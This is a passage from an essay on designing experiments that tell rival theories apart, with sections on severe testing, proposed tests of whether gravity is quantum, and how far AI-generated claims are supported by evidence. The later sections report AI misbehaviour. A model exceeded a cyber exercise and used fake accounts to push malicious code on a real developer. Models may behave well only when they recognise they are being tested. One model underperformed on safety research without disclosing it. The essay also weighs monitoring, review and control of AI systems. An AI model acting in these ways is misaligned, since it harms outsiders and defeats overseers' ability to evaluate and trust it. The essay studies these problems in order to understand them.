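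where π₁ and π₂ are the models' current probabilities. If σ is the same at both concentrations, the high one scores about 30,000 times better than the low one. As Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, explain, the criterion is an upper limit on the expected information, which critics found a strange thing to maximize. It can grow without limit, although no experiment can yield more than 1 bit about which of two models is right. It is better for ranking experiments than for deciding whether any of them is worth the money.

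T-optimal design, which Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced in 1975, deals with the adjustable parameters directly. As Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022), in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, describe it, the designer treats one model as true and lets the rival adjust its parameters θ to fit as well as it can. The remaining misfit is

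$$T=\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,[f_1(x_i)-f_2(x_i,\theta)]^2$$

where wᵢ is the share of the measurements made at xᵢ. The best plan is the one that makes T as large as possible.

Suppose the first model is y = x², the rival is any straight line, and measurements are possible from x = −1 to x = 1. Measuring only at the two ends could not distinguish the models, because the line y = 1 passes through both points. The T-optimal plan puts a quarter of the measurements at each end and half in the middle. The best-fitting line is then y = ½, which misses every point by ½, so T is 0.25. However, the designer generally has to assume parameter values for the model treated as true. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) shows that a plan can lose much of its efficiency if those values are wrong.

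### What these calculations leave out

All of these methods can only distinguish between theories already on the list. The BICEP2 team's comparison, for example, left out dust. Yuh and colleagues try to reduce this problem by letting a language model add to the list. The model proposes equations, and a separate program fits them, weighs them and picks the experiment with the highest expected gain. The program then shows the model where the equations fit badly, so it can propose better ones. In one run, the correct equation was not on the list at first but appeared after nine observations.

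This system predicted new results better than systems in which the language model did more of the work. In a separate comparison, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 twelve equations that included the correct one, which the model picked in 79% of runs. The program picked it in 85%. All the tasks were simulations with known answers that the system could express, so they don't show how it would handle a theory that needs a new concept.

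Another precaution is to test each theory on its own against the data, as well as comparing it with its rivals. Olofsson and colleagues describe a χ² test that discards any model whose errors are too large, even if none remain. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) goes further and proposes choosing experiments partly for their ability to reveal that a model is wrong.

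The calculation also has to include doubts about the instrument. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the apparatus in the first experiment is faulty and gives a positive result half the time, whichever theory is true. The probabilities of a positive result under the two theories become 0.82 and 0.18, and the expected gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. Checking the apparatus first may be more useful than building a better one.

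Expected information gain doesn't account for cost unless someone adds it. If the first experiment costs $1 million and the second costs $5,000, a hundred runs of the second would reveal more for half the price. But if all hundred runs used the same badly calibrated instrument, they would all have the same calibration error.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, who objected to merely comparing the stated theories, argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. In the example, the second experiment is not a severe test of A, because it would give a positive result 80% of the time if B were true. The first experiment is a more severe test, because A would have failed it 90% of the time if B were true.

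Severity applies to a particular claim after a particular result, and it doesn't require a prior probability. It also depends on how the claim was found. If an AI picked a theory out of a thousand because it fit the data, that fit is not a severe test of the theory.

"If it were false" is hard to assess because it covers all the theories nobody has stated. Mayo proposes testing narrower claims. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers tested whether the Sun bends starlight by the amount general relativity predicts or by half as much, as a Newtonian calculation suggests. The result could support a claim about the amount of bending without supporting the rest of general relativity. Bayesians reply that an improbable claim can still pass a severe test by luck, so an overseer who has to act also needs a prior probability for the claim. Mayo's standard is often easier to apply when deciding what an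 AI may say an experiment has shown.

### Testing whether gravity is quantum

Physicists may be able to test whether gravity is quantum at all without a giant collider. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed placing two tiny masses near each other, each in a superposition of two positions. There are then four combinations of positions, with different distances between the masses. If gravity is quantum, each combination changes its phase (its position in the quantum wave's cycle) by

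$$\phi=\frac{Gm^2t}{\hbar d}$$

where m is each mass, d the distance between them and t the time. For masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kg held for 2.5 seconds, the phase is about 0.8 radians at 0.2 mm and 0.2 radians at 0.7 mm. These differences entangle the masses. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) contrasts this with a classical theory in which each mass feels only the average gravitational field. There the masses do not become entangled.

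*Tests of constructor theory* (2026) argues that a positive result would exclude every classical theory that obeys certain general principles, such as locality. That would include theories nobody has thought of yet, which few experiments can rule out. But the result would not distinguish one quantum theory of gravity from another. An overseer who was 90% sure that gravity is quantum could gain up to 0.47 bits of information on that question, but none on the choice between string theory and a quantum rival that predicts the same entanglement.

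Nobody has yet run the test. *Gravity-induced entanglement assisted by an additional interaction using magic angle calibration* (2026) calls producing the entanglement directly "extremely demanding", because gravity between the small masses involved is weak compared with other disturbances. *The Role of Geometric Analysis in Interferometer Design and Optimization* (2026) says the proposals typically need masses of 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹² kg. In *Scientists Measure Gravitational Pull Between The Smallest Objects Yet*, Starr (2026) reported in November that the smallest masses whose attraction to each other has been measured are two silicon wafers of 7.6 milligrams each. Those wafers are at least 7 million times too heavy for the typical proposal, and they were not in a superposition.

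Physicists also dispute what entanglement would prove. The references in *Relativistic Gravity-Induced Entanglement via Frame Dragging* (2026) include a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement*, and a reply, *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement*. In *Millimetre-scale experiments can test the quantum nature of spacetime*, Oppenheim (2026) finds that in a broad class of classical theories, masses on opposite sides of a plane can become entangled only if their density is smeared over a distance similar to the gap between them. Such smearing would weaken the force between them about tenfold. Measuring the force at that distance to within tens of percent would therefore exclude this loophole, and is much easier than the entanglement test.

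Classical gravity should also have its own measurable effects. If the gravitational field of a mass in a superposition revealed exactly where the mass was, it would destroy the superposition. A classical field can avoid this only by being partly random, and the less it disturbs the superposition, the more random it must be. *Diffusion in the stochastic Klein-Gordon equation* (2025) describes measuring both the disturbance and the randomness as the simplest indirect test of whether gravity is quantum. If both were smaller than this trade-off allows, gravity could not be classical in this way.

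The required precision depends on the assumptions. Fabiano, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal noise in non-quantized gravity*, assume that Newton's law holds on average and that the evolution of the masses depends only on their present state. For two masses 1 mm apart, any gravity that cannot entangle them must then cause random accelerations about 1,000 times below what LISA Pathfinder, a European spacecraft, could detect. Oppenheim's figure is about 100,000 times below, because he allows gravity to change at short distances where nobody has tested it. Finding less noise than either figure would exclude the theories that figure applies to. Finding more would prove little, since many other things shake small masses.

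Such experiments have already eliminated some candidate theories. FQxI's *What kills Schrödinger's cat?* reported in September 2026 that an underground experiment had ruled out an early theory in which gravity destroys superpositions. But the main question was still open in 2026. Oppenheim has a particular interest in the answer because these tests could refute his own theory, in which gravity is classical.

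### Experiments designed by AI

AI can also help design the apparatus. In *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (2016), Mario Krenn and colleagues described Melvin, a program that assembles optical parts such as mirrors and beam splitters at random and calculates the quantum state each arrangement would produce. It keeps the arrangements that produce the desired state and reuses them as parts in later attempts. One of its designs entangled three photons in a way the team had failed to work out themselves, and physicists built a version of it in 2018.

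Krenn later used a more systematic search to design gravitational-wave detectors with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari. Their program started with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and adjusted all the settings to reduce the noise in the simulated signal. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), they estimate that the best designs could search up to 50 times as much of the universe for some events. Nobody has built any of these detectors, so the estimate depends on the simulation including every important source of noise.

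These programs searched for a quantum state or a sensitive detector, not for a test between theories. A similar program could search for the apparatus with the highest expected information gain per dollar, but it would need to calculate each theory's predictions for every design. It could do this for quantum and classical accounts of two small masses, but not yet for Chandrasekaran's theory, which leaves out the matter that any apparatus is made of.

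## What may an AI assert before the evidence is in, and when may people act on it?

Even the best experiment takes time. Until the result comes in, an AI that has produced a theory has to choose how to describe it, and an overseer has to decide what to do about the theory.

### Believing, accepting and pursuing

People can rely on a theory without believing that it is true, as van Fraassen's view of unobservable things implies. Engineers use Newtonian mechanics to send probes to Mars because its errors are too small to matter, although they know that general relativity is more accurate. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described this kind of acceptance as a policy of using a statement as a premise. For example, a defence lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that the client is innocent, whatever the lawyer privately believes.

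Larry Laudan added a weaker attitude in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, which is to work on a theory without yet accepting it. Scientists often do this, and Laudan thought it reasonable when a theory has recently been solving problems faster than its rivals, even if the rivals have solved more in total. John Dalton's atomic theory was in that position in the early nineteenth century. It left much of chemistry unexplained, but it quickly explained why elements combine in fixed proportions.

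A theory can be worth pursuing even when it is far too improbable to believe. In an earlier example, the overseer gave a theory of gravity a 2% chance of being true. Suppose that the theory, if true, would be worth a thousand times the cost of a year's work on it, and that a year's work would then have a 10% chance of yielding that value. The expected return is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1, or twice the cost. An AI could therefore recommend further work on the theory without claiming that it is probably true.

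This is harder to apply when AI produces the theories. At most 50 rival theories can each have a probability of 2%, so an overseer who receives 500 can't use this reasoning to justify funding them all. Laudan's criterion doesn't help with a week-old theory, which has had no time to make progress.

### What the evidence licenses

Li's framework distinguishes a hypothesis from the claims people make about it, and also gives a procedure for wording those claims. Each claim has four parts: the hypothesis, the strength of the assertion, the conditions under which the hypothesis is supposed to hold, and its status, such as "possible", "supported" or "discovered". A writer can adjust each part separately until the evidence supports the whole claim. Li offers a ladder of claims as a template that each field has to adapt.

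| Level | What the AI may say | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It proposed a possible mechanism | Plausibility and agreement with the literature |
| 1 | A model or simulation supports the mechanism | Computational checks, including for leaked answers |
| 2 | Experiments in one system support it | Controls and statistics |
| 3 | Independent data support it | Another laboratory, data set or group of patients |
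| 4 | The mechanism is a cause | Interventions and negative controls |
| 5 | It holds generally, within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| 6 | It can support a drug, a material or another use | Evidence that it is safe and works in practice |

Li thinks much of the evidence that AI science systems currently report is around levels 1 to 3, while public descriptions can drift towards levels 4 to 6. One worked example is Google's Co-Scientist, which suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. The evidence supports saying that selected candidates acted against the cancer in certain cell lines, but not that Co-Scientist discovered new treatments.

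The gap between the evidence a claim needs and the evidence it has is what Li calls epistemic debt:

$$\text{debt}=\max\{0,\ \text{evidence required}-\text{evidence available}\}$$

When a claim goes further than its evidence, a writer can collect more evidence or weaken the claim. The formula gives only a rough diagnosis, since there is no common scale for a proof, a simulation and a clinical trial. A claim can also be true even though the evidence does not yet justify asserting it.

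Consider a sentence that someone might write about Chandrasekaran's paper: "AI has discovered the quantum theory of gravity, which explains the entropy of black holes." The theory leaves out matter, so the hypothesis should be a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. "Explains" is too strong for an entropy that nobody has measured, but "reproduces the expected value" would be accurate. The match with Sen's coefficient holds for large non-rotating black holes. "Discovered" should become "proposed", and a human physicist is the paper's author. The sentence and its partner could then read:

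- **Licensed:** "A physicist working with an AI has proposed a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. If its assumptions are consistent, it reproduces the expected entropy of large non-rotating black holes."
- **Not licensed:** "This theory describes our universe better than its rivals do."

The second line is useful because readers otherwise tend to fill it in themselves. But the ladder suits laboratory science better than theoretical physics. It has no rung for a theory that is mathematically sound but untested, as Chandrasekaran's would be if all its gaps were closed. Li leaves each field to decide how much evidence a level requires, which is what people usually disagree about. Li's paper is also a conceptual proposal and doesn't test whether writers who use the ladder make fewer excessive claims.

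### Recording what an AI believed, and why

To check a claim against its evidence, an overseer needs to know what the AI tested and how the results changed its conclusions. Agents usually scatter this information through long logs. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe software that makes an agent keep a register, which they call the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol.

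The agent enters each hypothesis in the register with a prediction that could test it, a prior probability and a reason for the prior. When it gets a result, it records whether the result supports the hypothesis and states a new probability. The register never deletes an entry and rejects any change in probability that has no evidence attached. The agent can call a hypothesis "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or above and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below.

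Takahara and Mizoguchi tried this on three questions about crystals. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to find out which structures a fast simulation program favoured for each compound in a family, and why. In one run it entered 16 hypotheses and settled them all. The register also keeps the hypotheses that failed. For double perovskites, a textbook explanation of the atomic arrangement fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and a revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. An ordinary planning agent with the same model and scientific tools used 83% of its steps for tests and none for updating beliefs.

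That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the ordinary agent had no register in which to record a belief. Takahara and Mizoguchi also didn't compare how often the two agents were right. The agent with the register chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so the register shows what the agent concluded from a result, not whether the conclusion was reasonable. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor next.

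No hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Perhaps the agent gave high priors only to good hypotheses, or perhaps, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, it didn't test the hypotheses it rated highly hard enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported". If a merged hypothesis includes all the claims of the earlier ones, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Merging four independent hypotheses at 0.9 each would justify a prior of only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

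Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Their program, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses and marks every experiment as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each one. When the agent revises a hypothesis, the tree records which conflicts the new version resolves and which earlier successes it loses. The tree also lists gaps that no hypothesis explains. The agent must review the whole tree before it submits an answer.

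The tests used simulated worlds with hidden laws, such as an altered law of gravity that the agent had to work out by measuring forces. Three small models recovered more of these laws with EpiCompass than with a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. It kept a belief despite recognizing evidence against it in 9.5% of runs, down from 15.7%, and made claims that its own data did not support in 19.8%, down from 25.1%.

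Record-keeping was only part of the cause, because EpiCompass also makes the model draft four hypotheses at a time and choose one. When the team removed only the belief updates, accuracy on a chemistry benchmark fell from 79.0% to 67.9%, but performance on one of the two physics benchmarks hardly changed. About one run in five still contained an unsupported claim. The probabilities in the tree always add up to 1 across the hypotheses the agent has kept, and the catch-all hypothesis gets no probability. Unexplained gaps are listed in words.

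### Too many papers to check

A register is useful only if someone has time to read it. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152.

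Few scientists write more than 24 papers a year, so the limit mostly affects people who would otherwise submit in bulk. It sensibly makes someone whose agents produce fifty drafts a month decide which two deserve other people's attention. But the limit doesn't depend on what a paper claims, so it delays a careful third paper but not an exaggerated first one. It also doesn't address the more basic shortage of people who can tell whether a paper is right.

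### Does accepting a claim depend on the cost of being wrong?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said people should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

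Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. A batch of polio vaccine might be intended for children or for animals, and the same probability that it is safe could justify using it on the animals but not on the children. A scientist who accepted that the vaccine was safe would have to choose between the two standards without knowing which one applied. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis.

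The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in 2000. Her main example was a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Other pathologists later examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks causing needless regulation, while not counting it risks leaving people exposed. The pathologist makes this choice before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas therefore thought that scientists must consider the consequences of error throughout their work. She accepted that values may affect how much evidence is enough, but held that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it.

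Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is the better starting point for an AI, which usually can't know everyone who will use its results. Douglas shows why a probability alone is not enough, but an AI can deal with her problem more easily than a pathologist can. It can run the analysis once with the borderline slides counted as tumours and once without them, and report both results. If the probability that dioxin causes cancer is 0.90 in the first analysis and 0.70 in the second, an overseer can see how much the result depends on that choice. Somebody still has to decide which alternatives the AI should run, and no list of them will be complete.

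### The threshold for acting

An overseer who has a probability p can work out whether to act on it. Let B be the benefit of acting if the claim is true and C the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average when

$$pB-(1-p)C>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If C is nine times B, it is 0.9.

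Suppose an AI reports that a drug prevents a disease and gives this a probability between 0.68 and 0.94, depending, as in the earlier example, on how well a theory nobody has stated would predict the data. A health ministry thinks the harm of giving everyone the drug if it doesn't work would be nine times the benefit if it does, so it should act only if the probability is above 0.9. That threshold falls inside the AI's range, so the range does not settle the decision. If the harm and benefit were equal, the threshold would be 0.5 and the ministry should act, because the whole range is above it. If the harm were twenty times the benefit, the threshold would be about 0.95 and the ministry should not act. The ministry therefore needs a narrower range only when the harm is between about 2 and 16 times the benefit.

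### When is a test worth waiting for?

The ministry could also run a trial first. Suppose the trial has a 0.9 chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't, and the ministry will use the drug only after a positive result. The table gives the average outcome of each policy in units of B, before subtracting the cost of the trial.

| Policy | If the probability is 0.68 | If the probability is 0.94 |
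|---|---|---|
| Use the drug now | −2.20 | 0.40 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Run the trial, and use the drug if it is positive | 0.32 | 0.79 |

A positive result would raise the range to between 0.95 and 0.99, above the threshold, and a negative result would lower it to between 0.19 and 0.64, below the threshold. The ministry could therefore decide after the trial without knowing which end of the original range was right. Compared with the best choice available without a trial, the trial is worth 0.32B at one end of that range and 0.39B at the other, so the ministry should be willing to pay about a third of B for it.

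Delay can also do harm, because people may fall ill while the trial runs. If waiting destroyed more than 46% of the benefit, a ministry confident in the 0.94 probability would do better to act at once. A weak trial may not be worth even a short delay. If a positive result had a 0.9 chance when the drug works and a 0.8 chance when it doesn't, then at a probability of 0.68 neither result would change the decision, so the trial would be worth nothing. At 0.94 it would be worth about 0.01B.

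When no test is possible, an overseer can sometimes reduce C, the harm done if the claim is wrong. Giving a drug to a few hundred closely watched volunteers risks far less than giving it to a whole country, so it can be justified at a lower probability that the claim is true. For theories of quantum gravity, almost the only decisions are which ones to fund and what to say about them, and a mistake about either does relatively little harm.

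### The claim that an AI system is safe

Mistakes can do far more harm when the claim is about AI itself. A developer who says a new model is safe to use is making an empirical claim, based largely on the model's good behaviour in tests. A model with the aims its developer intended would behave well in tests, but so would one that behaves well only under test-like conditions, either because it has learned to recognize them or because its good behaviour doesn't carry over to other conditions.

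Passing tests is stronger evidence that a model has the intended aims if the tests can be mistaken for real use. Suppose that a model with the intended aims passes every test, while a model with other aims passes the tests it recognises and fails those it mistakes for real use. If it mistakes 5% of tests for real use, independently of one another, its chance of passing 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Passing all 100 would then favour the intended aims by a Bayes factor of about 170. If it recognises every test, the Bayes factor is 1 however many tests the model passes.

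The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected, as it usually did then. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Newer models behaved better, but in 2026 Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because their training had improved or because they could detect that they were being evaluated.

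Both explanations predict good behaviour in ordinary tests, so more such tests would not settle the disagreement. A better test changes what the model believes about its situation. Anthropic took the record of a cybersecurity incident in which Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it thought it was in a simulation, and edited it to give clearer signs that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm and still attacked. This counts against the claim that it misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake. Anthropic regards the misalignment as narrow because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given. That distinction is fair, but an agent that attacks outsiders to finish its task is still dangerous.

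Evidence from weaker models is also a limited guide to more capable ones. A model that can't tell a test from real use will behave the same in both, so its good behaviour in tests is informative. If a more capable successor can tell them apart, the same score is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when tested. Test results therefore tend to become less informative as models improve, even though people need them more.

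### What METR made of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm as of July. Its reasons were that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic didn't know about was very unlikely, and that even if some misalignment existed, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It drew on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and an assessment of the new models.

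This is a better case than a list of test scores. It makes separate claims that a critic can attack one at a time, and Anthropic rated some modestly, calling certain harms only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic also stated the main ways it could be wrong. The models might hide capabilities or recognize tests more often than it believed, their behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment might appear only in untested conditions.

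Like agreement among experts, several layers of protection help most if they fail for different reasons. If there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model could deceive both the alignment assessment and the monitoring, adding a third layer that it could also deceive would not reduce the chance of missing that model below 5%.

METR, which evaluates AI models, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on the safeguards or alignment training having worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After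 seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In Li's terms, METR thought the claim was probably true but that Anthropic's evidence did not license it. The two judgements are consistent because METR had a different reason for the conclusion, based on what the models were unable to do. A model's inability is easier to test than its intentions, provided the model tries its best, but the next model may not have the same limits. An overseer therefore can't assume that METR's agreement about July's models applies to their successors.

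Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' criticisms deserve more weight than their agreement, because a reviewer who sees only the developer's account is more likely to miss a danger than to invent a gap in the argument.

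In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of AI dangerously speeding up research and development was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had far more access by then, but this did not remove the ambiguity in the evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from readers had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

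In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She worries that people are discussing how outsiders should verify developers' claims before developers have made claims precise enough to verify.

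### How safe is safe enough?

Calling a risk "low" is not precise enough for deciding whether to act. If a catastrophe would be 9,999 times as bad as using the model would be good, the model should have at least a 99.99% chance of being safe, which means a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would be ten times too high, even though people would ordinarily call it low.

It is very hard to show through testing alone that a risk is that small. If n independent trials produce no failures, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

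Developers can reply that waiting also does harm. A model can't help cure diseases while its release is delayed, and if a less careful company would release an equally capable one next month, holding back prevents little of the harm. Both points are arithmetically correct, since B and C measure the difference that acting makes. But every company can make the second argument about its competitors, and if they all do, the total risk is the same as if nobody had considered the risk. An overseer responsible for the whole industry, such as a government, should use the total harm. Cotra notes that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so waiting is at least possible.

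### Letting AI do the alignment research

Some researchers hope that AI will supply the missing methods for giving AI systems the aims that people intend. If AI can produce theories of physics by the thousand, it might also produce these methods. The most important results would be about systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody could fully test those results before such systems exist.

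The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, argues in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that there is a real chance of success, though he also describes many ways to fail. He separates empirical alignment research, where experiments on existing models provide feedback, from conceptual research, where people mostly have to judge arguments. AI could do the empirical work first. That might produce better ways to read a model's internal states and predict how its training will carry over to new situations, which would give people grounds to trust AI with conceptual work. People could judge a result by examining either the result itself or the process that produced it.

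John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that AI systems will produce "slop", work that looks right to people who can't tell that it isn't. He considers this the greatest danger, ahead of a scheming AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the alignment problem, had similarly argued that because experts disagree deeply about which existing proposals are any good, training an AI on their approval would teach it to be convincing. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, answered that in most fields checking an idea is much easier than thinking of it, and he expects the same to be true of alignment.

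The chance that an approved proposal will work depends heavily on how well reviewers reject bad ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 100 proposals would work, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. On average, they will approve 4.5 good proposals and 28.5 bad ones, so an approved proposal has only about a 14% chance of working. If training on approval makes the bad proposals more convincing, and reviewers come to approve 80% of them, that chance falls to about 6%. If better tools let reviewers reject 99% of the bad ones, it rises to about 83%. Carlsmith and his critics largely disagree about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

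Christiano is probably right about proposals that make predictions about current models, because experiments can expose the bad ones. His argument is weaker for claims about a far more capable system, because a reviewer has nothing to check them against. Carlsmith's plan also requires the AI to do its best, which a good record on other work does not guarantee. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

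For now, people can freely pursue an AI's alignment proposals and accept them for limited purposes, such as training a model that isn't capable of serious harm. Relying on a proposal to control a much more capable system is different, because building that system would be the first full test. A developer, unlike the health ministry, can't wait for the result before acting.

The developer can instead increase capability in small steps and check each new model with methods that worked on the last one, so that each step goes only a little beyond the evidence. But this fails if behaviour changes suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists as one way its own argument could fail. If each of twenty steps has an independent 1% chance of causing such a change, the chance of at least one is about 18%.
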